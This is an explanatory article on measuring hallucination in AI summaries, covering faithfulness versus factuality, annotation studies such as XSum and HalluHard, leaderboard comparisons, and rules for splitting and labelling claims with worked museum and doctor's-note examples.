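# Measuring hallucination in summarisation: how often summaries depart from their source, and how much it matters

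## What hallucination means when there is a source document

In work on language models, hallucination usually means fluent output that lacks a basis, and what counts as a basis depends on the task. In a summary, a hallucination is a statement that the source document contradicts or does not support, whereas in an answer to a question with no document attached, it is a false statement.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the word to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Summarisation researchers adopted that sense. The looser sense of "factually wrong" spread later, as models became more capable. Both senses are still in use, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the overlapping schemes for classifying hallucinations as a sign that the field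 has not agreed on its terms.

### One source, one summary, four claims

Suppose the source document, meaning the text the model has to summarise, consists of two sentences:

> The Bob Marley Museum in Kingston opened in 1987. It occupies the house where the singer lived.

A model returns this summary:

> The museum in Bob Marley's former home opened in December 1987. Marley had died in 1981.

The example is artificial, and its source deliberately gives the wrong date. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, the fifth anniversary of Marley's death, according to *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a New York Times report syndicated in The Star.

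A claim is the smallest statement in a summary that a reader can check on its own. This summary has four, because "December 1987" contains two: the source gives a year and no month. A claim is supported if a reader could conclude it from the source document alone, so a paraphrase or a plain inference counts as support. Faithfulness is the agreement of a summary with its source document, whether or not the source is true. Factuality is the agreement of a statement with the world, whether or not the source contains it. The two properties are independent, which gives four combinations:

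| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the source** | The museum is in Marley's former home. | The museum opened in 1987. |
| **Not supported by the source** | Marley died in 1981. | The museum opened in December. |

A faithfulness test flags the bottom row, and a factuality test flags the right-hand column. Both would flag the invented month and pass the claim about the house, but they give opposite results for the year of opening and the year of death.

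If the source gives the wrong year, the error is in the source, and a model that repeats it has summarised correctly. A summary can therefore be faithful to its source and still be false. This happened with Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written answers at the top of its search results. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post claiming he had won a hot-dog-eating championship that never took place. A day later, AI Overviews listed him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited the victory.

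### Contradictions and unsupported additions

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) divided hallucinations in summaries into intrinsic and extrinsic. As the terms are now commonly used, an intrinsic hallucination, or contradiction, is a claim that conflicts with the source document. An extrinsic hallucination, or unsupported addition, is a claim that the source neither states nor rules out. Both flagged claims in the Marley summary are unsupported additions. A claim that the museum opened in 1988 would have been a contradiction.

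If it had written 1986, that would also have been a contradiction, even though 1986 is the right year. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of hard summarisation cases with human labels, gives a simpler example. If a passage states that water has a smell, a summary that calls water odourless is a hallucination, even though it is common knowledge that water is odourless. In most contradictions, the summary is also factually wrong. When asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google's AI Overview stated that there was no record of his induction, but linked to the organisation's own page, which lists him.

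### True, but not in the source

Most arguments over the definition concern claims like the one about Marley's death. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) give a typical example in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*. A BBC article refers throughout to "Mr Juncker", but the machine-generated summary uses "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". His title and first name are not in the article, but both are correct, and most readers would welcome them.

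Cao and colleagues concluded that such additions are not always undesirable. Maynez and colleagues were also willing to accept hallucinations that improve a summary, provided the content is factual, though they acknowledged that researchers had reached no consensus. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also allows that true additions could improve a summary. The argument against accepting them is that someone who reads a summary in place of the document cannot tell a correct title from an invented one, since neither appears in the source.

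Definitions of hallucination differ. Bao and colleagues count a true statement that is not in the source as a hallucination, but label it "benign". Liu and colleagues label a claim "unknown" when the chosen reference does not show whether it is true, and do not automatically count it as a hallucination.

In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) express the disagreement in symbols, where R is the reference text and c is a claim in the model's output.

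- The faithfulness test flags the output if, for at least one claim, R ⊭ c: the reference does not give sufficient evidence for c.
- The factual-correctness test flags the output if, for at least one claim, R ⊨ ¬c (the reference contradicts c), or c is a specific factual statement and is untrue.

A true addition fails the faithfulness test but passes the factual one. The factual test also flags any contradiction of the reference, R, so using it means assuming that R is correct. That assumption is reasonable for an answer key but less so for an arbitrary document.

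The choice between measuring faithfulness and measuring factual correctness can greatly change the result. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers to general-knowledge questions for factual correctness, then asked language models to label the same answers. On the 300 answers from one small model, Gemma-2-9B, the judge GPT-5.4 raised 127 false alarms when its instructions described faithfulness and 16 on the same answers when they described factual correctness. The gap may well be smaller for summaries of full articles, because these questions had very short reference answers and nearly any elaboration went beyond them. Valjakka and colleagues say that faithfulness is often the intended target in summarisation.

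For measurement there is a practical reason to keep the strict definition and record truth separately. An evaluator who counts every unsupported claim and notes which are true can later subtract the true ones, whereas an evaluator who never flagged them cannot put them back. (What to do with claims that are arguably implied by the source is a further problem.)

### How often and how bad

Frequency is how often hallucination occurs, counted per summary, per claim or per length of text. Severity is how much harm a hallucination could do to a reader who relies on it.

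Two systems that summarise hospital letters could each hallucinate in 5 summaries out of 100. One adds the consultant's correct first name, which the letters don't give, while the other changes the dose of a drug. Their hallucination rates are the same, but the second system is less safe. A single score weighted by severity can also hide this difference, because a system with many trivial errors can get the same score as one with a few dangerous errors.

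Even a crude separation can change a ranking. When Bao and colleagues left benign cases out, Claude 3.5 Sonnet hallucinated in 62% of its summaries and ranked fifth of ten models. When they counted benign cases, it hallucinated in 84% and fell to joint seventh. (The rates are so high because the collection contains only summaries on which automatic detectors had disagreed.)

### The first large count

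Maynez and colleagues drew 500 articles at random from the test portion of XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC news articles, each paired with a one-sentence summary by the journalist who wrote it. Four summarisation systems of the time each produced a one-sentence summary of every article, and the journalists' summaries made a fifth set, for 2,500 summaries in all. Three trained annotators read each summary with its article and marked the words that the article did not support. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three had marked at least one word in common.

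| Author of the summaries | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either kind | Extrinsic, and summary judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen (recurrent network that can copy words from the source) | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 2.2% |
| TConvS2S (convolutional network) | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 5.0% |
| TranS2S (transformer trained from scratch) | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 3.4% |
| BertS2S (transformer built on the pretrained model BERT) | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 6.6% |
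| BBC journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | not assessed |

All percentages are shares of the 500 summaries in each set, and some summaries contain both kinds of hallucination. "Intrinsic" here covers any misuse of material from the article, not just contradictions. One example is calling someone a "former" candidate when the article does not confirm it.

Later papers quote conflicting figures for this result. *HALT-RAG* (Goswami and Kurra, 2025) gives "over 70%", which fits the table. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala, 2026) gives "over 30%", which badly understates it. Cao and colleagues give 64.1% for the BERT-based system, but that figure counts only extrinsic hallucinations. The share of summaries with either kind is 73.1%.

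In the journalists' row, 77% of summaries count as hallucinated because an XSum summary is the article's opening sentence, separated from the rest, and reporters put facts there that they do not repeat later. The four systems learned from such sentences, so their rates reflect the training data as well as the models. These rates are a poor guide to how often a current model hallucinates when asked to summarise a page.

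Annotators then used Wikipedia and Google Search to judge whether each hallucinated machine summary was true as a whole. All three annotators agreed that 86 of the roughly 1,335 machine summaries with an extrinsic hallucination were true (about 6%). For BertS2S, the best of the four models, the share was about 10%. Maynez and colleagues concluded that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous.

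That conclusion is harsher than the method warrants, because one wrong detail makes a whole summary count as wrong, however many correct additions it contains. For example, one system that was not in the final count correctly supplied the year 2016 for a London mayoral election but invented a politician called Zac Goldwin in the same sentence. Cao and colleagues later labelled names, dates and numbers individually in 800 XSum summaries by a newer model, BART. They found 441 true additions and 421 that were false or that they could not verify. Labelling details instead of whole summaries would by itself have raised the share of true additions. BART may also have learned more facts, and the two studies do not show how much each difference contributed.

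The standard automatic scores had barely reflected these problems. ROUGE, the usual one, counts the words and phrases that a machine summary shares with a human-written reference summary. For an article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, PtGen produced a sentence beginning "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London". The party, the first name and the outcome are all wrong. Yet the sentence scored 45.7 on single-word overlap, higher than the best system's average of 38.4 across the 500 articles.

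ROUGE compares a summary with a reference summary, not with the source document. A few wrong words barely lower the score when the surrounding words match, and where the reference itself contains unsupported details, as most in this study did, a system scores higher for reproducing them. The rank correlation between ROUGE and human judgements of faithfulness was between 0.16 and 0.20, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. BERTScore, which compares meanings rather than exact words, reached 0.19. A classifier that estimated whether the summary followed from the source article reached 0.43, a moderate correlation.

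### When accuracy and support move apart

In a recent test of Google's AI Overviews, factuality improved while faithfulness declined. At the request of The New York Times, the start-up Oumi ran 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers, in October 2025 and again in February 2026. Between the two runs, Google replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2, with Gemini 3. The Star reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. The share of "ungrounded" answers, whose cited pages did not completely support them, also rose, from 37% to 56%.

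The accuracy figures cover all the answers, while the 37% and 56% are shares of the correct answers only. About 54% of all answers were therefore both correct and fully supported in October (85% × 63%), and about 40% in February (91% × 44%). Oumi itself reports 39% for February.

The two measures also differ in scope, since accuracy concerns only the answer to the question asked, while full support requires backing for every claim. An overview that gives the right year and adds one unsupported remark is accurate but ungrounded. If the Gemini 3 overviews contained more claims, the ungrounded share would have risen even if each claim was as reliable as before. Oumi does not report the number of claims per overview, but it does report that the cited pages supported 67% of individual claims.

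Oumi assumed that the cited pages were the source document, because it could not see what text Google had given the model. It used the cited passages and each page's title and address, so a claim that the model took from elsewhere on the same page could look unsupported. The labels came from Oumi's own unreleased detector, and the hand check it describes for accurate overviews covered 25. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. Errors in the answer key would distort the accuracy figure directly, but would affect the support figure only by changing which answers count as correct.

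## Why summarisation is easier to test than open-ended writing

Someone checking a summary has all the evidence from the start, because only the source document counts. If a model wrote the text without a source document, the checker first has to find evidence and decide when to stop looking.

Suppose a user attached no document, asked for a short paragraph on the Bob Marley Museum, and received the same two sentences as before: the museum in Marley's former home opened in December 1987, and Marley had died in 1981. The text still contains four claims, but they take more work to check.

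| Step | Summary of a supplied document | Open-ended text |
|---|---|---|
| Split the text into claims | Four claims | Four claims |
| Find the evidence | Read the source document | Search the web, books or archives, and decide when to stop |
| Judge the evidence | Nothing to judge: the source counts even if it is wrong | Decide which source to believe when they disagree |
| Date the facts | No date needed | Decide the date on which each claim has to be true |
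| Decide | Supported or not supported | True, false or not found |
| Handle a refusal | Record it separately | Decide whether "I don't know" is an error, a success or neither |

With the two-sentence source, the checker sees "1987" and accepts the year. Without it, a search might find one page that gives 1987 and another that gives 1986, and the checker has to choose between them. The month is even harder to check. If no page mentions December, the model may have invented it, or the fact may be in a newspaper archive that the search did not reach. In the summary test, the checker can mark the month as unsupported because it is not in the source. Open-ended writing is also harder to check when facts change over time. A ticket price, for example, may have been right when the model was trained but wrong when the checker looked it up.

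Refusals are hard to score. If "I don't know" counts as an error, a model does better by guessing, and if it counts as a success, a model that answers nothing gets a perfect score. A model asked for a summary has less reason to refuse, since the facts it needs are in the document. When it does refuse, the evaluator can record this in the answer rate, the share of test documents for which the model produces a summary.

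### What the evaluator gains

A summary test needs no reference answers, whereas a question-and-answer test needs someone to write and verify a correct answer to every question. Mistakes in those answers limit what the test can measure. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of open-ended answers, cites an estimated error rate of about 3% for SimpleQA, one such question-and-answer test. GPT-5 with web search already scores 95.1% on SimpleQA, which leaves little room to tell better models apart.

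Any document can become a test item, because no one has to write an answer key for it. Vectara, which sells hallucination-detection software and ranks models by how often their summaries hallucinate, expanded its test set from 1,000 articles to more than 7,700. A hospital could build a test set from its own letters, which no public question set covers.

Everyone checking a summary also works from the same passage, whereas people checking open-ended writing may disagree because they found different web pages. If two people disagree about a claim in a summary, they must have read the passage differently or applied different standards, and they can settle the disagreement by pointing to a sentence in the passage.

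Missing knowledge can't explain an error in a summary either. If a model gives the wrong year for an obscure museum, the right year may never have appeared in its training data, but that can't explain the mistake if the model was summarising a page that states the right year.

An August 2025 copy of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* gives two further reasons for testing summaries. First, outsiders don't know exactly what data each model was trained on, so they can't tell whether an answer departs from it. This matters only if hallucination is defined as a departure from training data. Second, judging answers without a reference would take a model at least as large as the ones being tested. This claim is too strong, because a judge can look things up. Fan and colleagues used GPT-5-mini with web search to check answers from the larger GPT-5.

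### What an open-ended test requires

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research, and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. After the model answers, a second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers. Every question comes with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

The citations make the answers checkable because a checker can compare each cited claim with the source the model named, rather than with everything ever published. This is close to checking a summary. However, the extraction step keeps only claims with a citation, so false statements without one are not counted.

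For each claim, an LLM judge (a general language model with instructions to label the output) runs up to five rounds of web search, with five results per round. It opens the most promising pages and PDFs, keeps the most relevant 1,500 words or so, and gives two verdicts:

- Reference: does the cited source exist, with the details as stated?
- Content: does the source back the claim?

A claim counts as a hallucination if either verdict is no. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but wrote that its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, when the questions must have answers that do not change over time. A checker who only confirmed that the paper exists would have passed the claim.

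Checking claims in open-ended writing takes a lot of searching. Fan and colleagues sampled up to 1,500 claims per model in each of the three non-coding subjects, which could mean up to 7,500 rounds of search per model and subject. Some evidence was still inaccessible, and they left out Gemini with web search because their judge could not open the links it returned.

Checking by hand is also slow. Two postgraduates took around ten hours to label about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, because they had to understand the papers first. They agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content verdicts. The judge matched their consensus on 87.9%. SAFE, an older checker that sees only the short excerpts a search engine displays, matched it on 81.8%, or about seven fewer claims.

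The table gives hallucination rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

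The average mixes two units, because the first three columns are shares of claims and the coding column is a share of whole answers. A coding answer fails if it contains any invented package, import or function call. A true statement counts as a hallucination here if the cited paper does not contain it, so the figures don't mean that 60% of what Claude Opus 4.5 wrote was false.

Search helped most with research and medical questions. For research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the reference failed. A claim counts as hallucinated if its reference fails or the source does not support it, so subtracting the reference failure rate from the total gives the share of claims that cite a real source that does not support them.

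| Model (research questions) | Reference wrong | Reference right, claim not backed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| The same with web search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| The same with web search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Nearly all of GPT-5.2's improvement came from citing sources that exist. It attached unsupported claims to real papers about as often as before, while Claude Opus 4.5 did so half as often. Fan and colleagues suggest that the kind of source matters. GPT retrieved more research papers, many of them PDFs that the models could not open, and Claude relied more on encyclopaedic pages. Some of the unsupported claims may therefore come from models describing papers they had not read. A summarisation test rules out this cause by supplying the text.

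Hallucination rates in open-ended writing depend heavily on the questions asked. OpenAI figures cited by Fan and colleagues show that models in the GPT-5 family, without web search, hallucinate in about 1% of claims on LongFact, which asks for long answers about well-documented topics. On HalluHard, GPT-5 averages 71.8%. The difference in topics does not explain the whole gap, because the two tests also use different checkers and HalluHard requires citations.

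### Does the easier test measure the wrong thing?

Fan and colleagues doubt that tests like summarisation measure hallucination cleanly. They think such tests also measure instruction-following, meaning whether a model can keep to the supplied text when told to. For example, the model that added the year of Marley's death to its summary did not misread anything, and the year was correct, but adding it breaks a rule such as Vectara's "Do not use your internal knowledge."

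The objection applies more to unsupported additions than to contradictions. A model that writes 1988 where the source has 1987 has got the source wrong, whatever its instructions were. Counting the two kinds of error separately shows how much of a model's rate might come from ignoring the instruction to keep to the source. For someone who needs a summary of a hospital letter, though, a model that cannot keep to what is in the letter is a problem whatever the reason.

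Some studies mix the two abilities. *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, which tested 37 Chinese and American models, found that most were better at avoiding "faithful" hallucinations than factual ones. This doesn't necessarily show that models handle documents better than open questions. HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models*, which describes the same research, counts omitted requirements and formatting errors as "faithful" hallucinations, so a model could do badly on that measure without adding any unsupported claims.

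A separate question is whether a good result on summaries carries over to other tasks. In the 2025 copy of its leaderboard, Vectara claimed that it does, and described the summarisation rate as "a good analogue to determine how truthful the models are overall". AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, gives a way to check. Its questions cover business, the humanities, science, health, law and software, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

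wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The denominator excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one.

The table compares three models from the first half of 2026. The summarisation figures are Vectara's for May, as reproduced by the software vendor CodingFleet, and the recall figures come from The Decoder.

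| Model | Hallucination rate in summaries (Vectara) | Hallucination rate on recall questions (AA-Omniscience) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.3% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 36% |

The order is exactly reversed. With only three models, that would happen by chance one time in six, but an earlier pair shows the same reversal. On Vectara's August 2025 leaderboard, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting hallucinated in 1.4% of summaries and Grok 4 in 4.8%. On AA-Omniscience, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) report hallucination rates of 81% for GPT-5 and 64% for Grok 4, although both answered 39% of the questions correctly. These five models show that a low rate in summaries does not guarantee a low rate elsewhere, so Vectara's broader claim fails, but they are too few to establish that the two abilities work against each other.

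Part of the contrast arises because AA-Omniscience calculates the hallucination rate as a share of only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Out of 100 questions, GPT-5 answers 39 correctly and about 49 wrongly (81% of the remaining 61). GPT-5.5 answers 57 correctly and about 37 wrongly (86% of the remaining 43). GPT-5.5 has the higher hallucination rate but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.7 does better than GPT-5.5 on both measures, since its rate of 36% means at most 36 wrong answers in 100, and fewer if it answers any correctly.

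AA-Omniscience mainly measures how readily a model guesses, and models differ widely in this. On version 1.1, Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4%, so it answers at most about 4 questions in 100 wrongly. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy when it introduced this version in October 2026, so the figure is not strictly comparable with earlier ones. In a side experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models often declined to answer about paintings or papers that did not exist, but tended to guess about obscure real ones. They suggest that a model has usually learned a little about an obscure item, and so has some chance of guessing right.

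Models have much less opportunity to make that kind of guess when summarising, so a summarisation test provides little information about it. AA-Omniscience does not test whether a model can report a document correctly. It also does not directly measure open-ended writing, because it uses short questions, which Fan and colleagues found that models decline far more often than requests for long answers.

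Summarisation results matter even if they do not generalise, because much real use of language models involves documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, as in Google's AI Overviews, software searches for relevant texts and a model writes an answer from them. Vectara compares the model's job to summarising search results. Professional work often has the same form. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal tasks that Artificial Analysis runs, checks each piece of work against the task's source documents and gives no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even when it meets every other criterion.

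The HalluHard results support this reply in part. Once the models could search, most of their remaining failures on research questions involved a real source that did not support the claim. But a search assistant must also find and open the right document, and a test that supplies the document skips both steps.

### A hallucination rate from a different task

Reports sometimes present a hallucination rate from one kind of test as if it came from another. The headline of Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* continues "despite alarming 60% hallucination rate", which a reader would naturally take to mean that 60% of the summaries contained hallucinations.

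The article describes a study by Abeer Alessa and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego. Seventy people read either original product reviews or summaries of them by language models. Of those who read summaries of positive reviews, 83.7% said they would buy the product, against 52.3% of those who read the originals. The 60% comes from another task: according to the article, the models hallucinated that often when users asked them questions about the reviews. (The article also describes a test in which models judged whether news descriptions were true, and does not make clear whether those results are part of the 60%.)

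For the summaries themselves, Live Science reports only that the models changed the sentiment of the reviews in 26.5% of cases. That is not a hallucination rate either, because a summary can make a lukewarm review sound enthusiastic by leaving out the complaints, without adding any unsupported claim.

### Where the advantage shrinks

The comparison so far assumes one document that a checker can read in full, which is less realistic when the document is long. One sentence is enough to show that a claim is supported, but the checker has to rule out every sentence in the document to show that it is unsupported. Vectara's current test set includes articles of up to 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or about 24,000 words. An article of that length takes more than an hour and a half to read at an ordinary speed. A checker who searches for keywords instead may miss a paraphrase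 and flag a claim that the document supports.

Vectara found that models hallucinate more when summarising longer articles and technical ones, such as an electronics manual. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 1.4% on the old test set, at its high setting, and above 10% on the new one, though Vectara had changed the instructions as well as the articles. Supplying a document makes claims easier to check, but the hallucination rate still depends heavily on which documents the evaluator chose.

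When a summary covers several documents, the checker has more to read and must watch for facts moved from one source to another. For example, if one hospital letter is about a patient and another is about the patient's mother, the summary could copy the mother's diagnosis word for word but wrongly attribute it to the patient.

When source documents conflict, the evaluator again has to judge evidence. Suppose a letter from March gives a dose of 5 mg and a letter from June gives 10 mg. A summary that says "the patient takes 5 mg" agrees with one letter and contradicts the other. The evaluator needs a rule, for example that the later letter prevails or that the summary must mention both doses. Choosing a rule requires the same decisions about dates and authority that make open-ended text hard to check.

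A faithfulness test still works when the source is wrong, because it only checks whether the source supports each claim. But a summary that passes can mislead the reader. If the June letter should have said 1 mg, a summary that repeats its 10 mg is faithful but dangerous, and finding the error requires checking the prescription.

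## Deciding what counts as unsupported

An evaluator needs a labelling rule precise enough that two people who read the same source and summary give the same labels. Most claims are easy to label, but the rule matters for claims that the source only implies, claims that are true but absent from the source, and claims that are nearly right.

An invented doctor's note will serve as the source document:

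> Cough for two weeks. No fever. Took amoxicillin last week. Wife has been vomiting. Review in ten days if no better.

A model returns this summary:

> A married patient has had a cough for two weeks, without fever, due to a chest infection. The patient took amoxicillin, an antibiotic, last week and has been vomiting. Review is due in ten days.

(Nobody wants a summary longer than the note, but it keeps the example small.)

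### Summary, sentence, span or claim

Giving the whole summary a single label is quickest, and it shows whether the summary is free of unsupported content, which readers care about. But the label doesn't show where an error is, and a summary with one error gets the same label as a summary with five. If labellers give a score instead, each of them has to decide how many points to deduct for an error.

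*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of scoring faithfulness on the same 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical articles. Three people scored each summary as a whole, and three people judged each clause as faithful or not, so that the score was the share of faithful clauses. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between labellers (roughly, how far apart their scores lay) averaged 14.0 points for whole summaries and 7.8 for clauses. For the stories alone, the averages were 18.5 and 6.8.

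Part of that improvement comes from how the scores are calculated. If two people each reject a different clause out of ten, both arrive at a score of 90, although they disagree about what is wrong. The whole-summary scores for the stories also came from an earlier study with different raters. Both methods put the summarising systems in the same order, so the main reasons to label clauses are precision and knowing where the errors are. Labelling clauses takes longer, but Krishna and colleagues found that labelling a random half of them ranked the summaries in much the same order as labelling all of them (a rank correlation of 0.89), though scores varied somewhat more between labellers.

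Sentences need little preparation, because software can find most of their boundaries. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) used them as the unit in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, for a set of 2,044 labelled sentences. But a whole sentence fails if any part of it does. The second sentence of the example contains a correct statement, a true addition and a bad error, and gets only one label.

Maynez and colleagues had annotators mark spans of words, as did Bao and colleagues. A span shows which words are unsupported, such as "due to a chest infection". But one annotator may mark "vomiting" and another "has been vomiting", which makes spans awkward to count and compare. There is also nothing obvious to mark when a summary leaves out a condition. For example, "Review is due in ten days" is wrong because it omits "if no better".

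Labelling by claim gives each statement its own label. Someone must first split the summary into claims, and how finely they split it affects the number of claims and therefore the hallucination rate. Splitting can also hide an error that comes from putting two statements together. *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (Reiter, 2025) gives the example of a basketball report in which Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and Isaiah Thomas "added" 15. Thomas scored 15, but for the other team. Both scores are right when checked separately, so a labeller who works by claim should finish by reading the whole summary for false impressions.

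### Splitting a compound sentence

The second sentence of the example, "The patient took amoxicillin, an antibiotic, last week and has been vomiting", contains three claims:

1. The patient took amoxicillin last week.
2. Amoxicillin is an antibiotic.
3. The patient has been vomiting.

Splitting a sentence into claims means giving each verb its own subject, turning inserted descriptions such as "an antibiotic" into separate statements, and replacing pronouns with names so that each claim makes sense alone. Conditions, hedges, negations and attributions stay attached to whatever they qualify. For example, "Review in ten days if no better" is one claim, because removing the condition changes the meaning.

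*HalluMeasure* (Akbar, Hossain and colleagues, 2024) splits three sentences about gadgets into ten claims. The statement that Samsung's Gear Blink could have a projected keyboard for typing in the air becomes three claims: Samsung has a product called Gear Blink, it could have a projected keyboard, and the keyboard would allow typing in the air. The second claim keeps the word "could". The method extracts claims from the whole text because one claim may draw on several sentences.

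Krishna and colleagues split sentences at conjunctions and punctuation, which is simpler but can leave fragments that nobody can check without the rest of the sentence. For example, splitting "allowing phone calls and alarms to intrude" at "and" would produce "alarms to intrude".

There is no natural point at which to stop splitting claims. "Took amoxicillin last week" could become two claims, one about the drug and one about the date, just as "December 1987" in the museum summary became a month and a year. Either level of detail works if labellers choose it before looking for errors and apply it to every summary. In practice, people agree well about this step. Two annotators checked each of 185 claims that Akbar and colleagues' software had extracted from 25 news summaries, and they disagreed about 12.

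### Eight claims under three rules

Split in this way, the summary contains eight claims. The table applies three possible rules to them:

- **Stated only:** accept a claim if the source states it in the same or equivalent words.
- **Source alone:** also accept what a reader could conclude from the source without outside facts.
- **Lenient:** also accept true background knowledge and harmless-looking simplifications.

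| Claim | Stated only | Source alone | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient has had a cough for two weeks. | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| The patient has no fever. | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| The patient took amoxicillin last week. | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| The patient is married. | Unsupported | Supported | Supported |
| Amoxicillin is an antibiotic. | Unsupported | Unsupported | Supported |
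| Review is due in ten days. | Unsupported | Unsupported | Supported |
| The patient has been vomiting. | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| A chest infection caused the cough. | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| **Unsupported claims** | **5 of 8 (62.5%)** | **4 of 8 (50%)** | **2 of 8 (25%)** |

For the same summary, the strictest rule gives a hallucination rate two and a half times that of the most lenient rule, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

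The source-alone rule is the best default because it follows from the definition of support and still allows rephrasing and condensing. The cases below need further instructions.

### Paraphrase, arithmetic and inference

Everyone accepts paraphrase in principle. Ding and colleagues call a sentence "explicitly supported" when the document implies it and contains an equivalent for each event, relation and state in it. In their collection, 61% of sentences met that standard. Another 13% were "implicitly supported", meaning that the document implied them but lacked some of those equivalents. People may reasonably disagree even about a paraphrase, and Bao and colleagues give "last August" rewritten as "the August of last year" as an example of such a "questionable" case.

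A labeller should accept arithmetic if the source supplies all the numbers, as when a summary changes "two weeks" to "fourteen days". Rounding needs its own instruction. Bao and colleagues label it questionable when a train that was 2 hours 45 minutes late becomes "almost 3 hours" late. A labeller should reject a calculation if the source leaves out a number it needs. One of Bao and colleagues' passages refers to the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and a summary gives the year as 2014. All the annotators accepted this, but Ding and colleagues point out that nobody can work out the year without knowing when the prize began.

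Claims that rest on everyday inference are harder to classify because studies differ on how strongly the source must imply them. Ding and colleagues require the document to imply the claim logically. Krishna and colleagues also accept claims that the source "heavily implied". Akbar and colleagues count a claim as supported if a reader would normally believe it given the source.

"The patient is married" passes all three tests, since the patient has a wife. "A chest infection caused the cough" fails the logical test, but a reader could well believe it about a patient with a cough who took amoxicillin. The doctor might have prescribed the drug for a dental abscess. A test of what readers would believe is therefore risky for medical notes, because a plausible guess can be mistaken for a diagnosis.

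Judging some inferences also takes expertise. A commenter on Reiter's post notes that dependence on insulin follows from type 1 diabetes but not from type 2. A labeller without medical knowledge can't tell whether the diagnosis supports a claim of insulin dependence, so specialist documents need labellers who know the subject.

### True background knowledge

The first section described the dispute over true additions, but the practical difficulty for a labeller is recognising them. Ding and colleagues give the example of an article that says the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore "a green jacket" in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986. A summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. A labeller who knows that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket will see a paraphrase, while one who doesn't will see an unsupported claim. Ding and colleagues criticise an earlier labelling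 scheme, AIS, for assuming a "generic hearer" when real labellers know different things.

Their solution is a separate category, "out-dependent". With D for the document, E for outside knowledge and s for the sentence, their main categories are:

- Supported: D ⊨ s. The document implies the sentence.
- Contradicting: D ⊨ ¬s. The document implies that the sentence is false.
- Out-dependent: D ⊭ s, but D ∪ E ⊨ s. The document implies the sentence only in combination with outside knowledge.
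- Fabricated: D implies neither s nor ¬s, and D ∪ E does not imply s either.

"Amoxicillin is an antibiotic" is out-dependent. A labeller who chooses that category must link to a reliable web page that confirms the missing fact. Labellers therefore do some of the searching that a summarisation test otherwise avoids, but only for sentences that the document does not support. About 9% of the sentences were out-dependent, so results can change considerably depending on how a test treats background knowledge.

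Ding and colleagues treat knowledge of language as part of every document, so "wife" implies "married". It is unclear how far this extends, because a dictionary also defines amoxicillin as an antibiotic. The written rule has to set a limit, for example by allowing the meanings of everyday words but not facts about named drugs, people or places.

### Lost hedges, conditions and attributions

The note has "Review in ten days if no better", and the summary has "Review is due in ten days". The summary's claim doesn't follow from the note, though a lenient labeller could argue that every summary leaves something out. Without the condition, even a patient who recovers has to come back, which is unnecessary according to the note.

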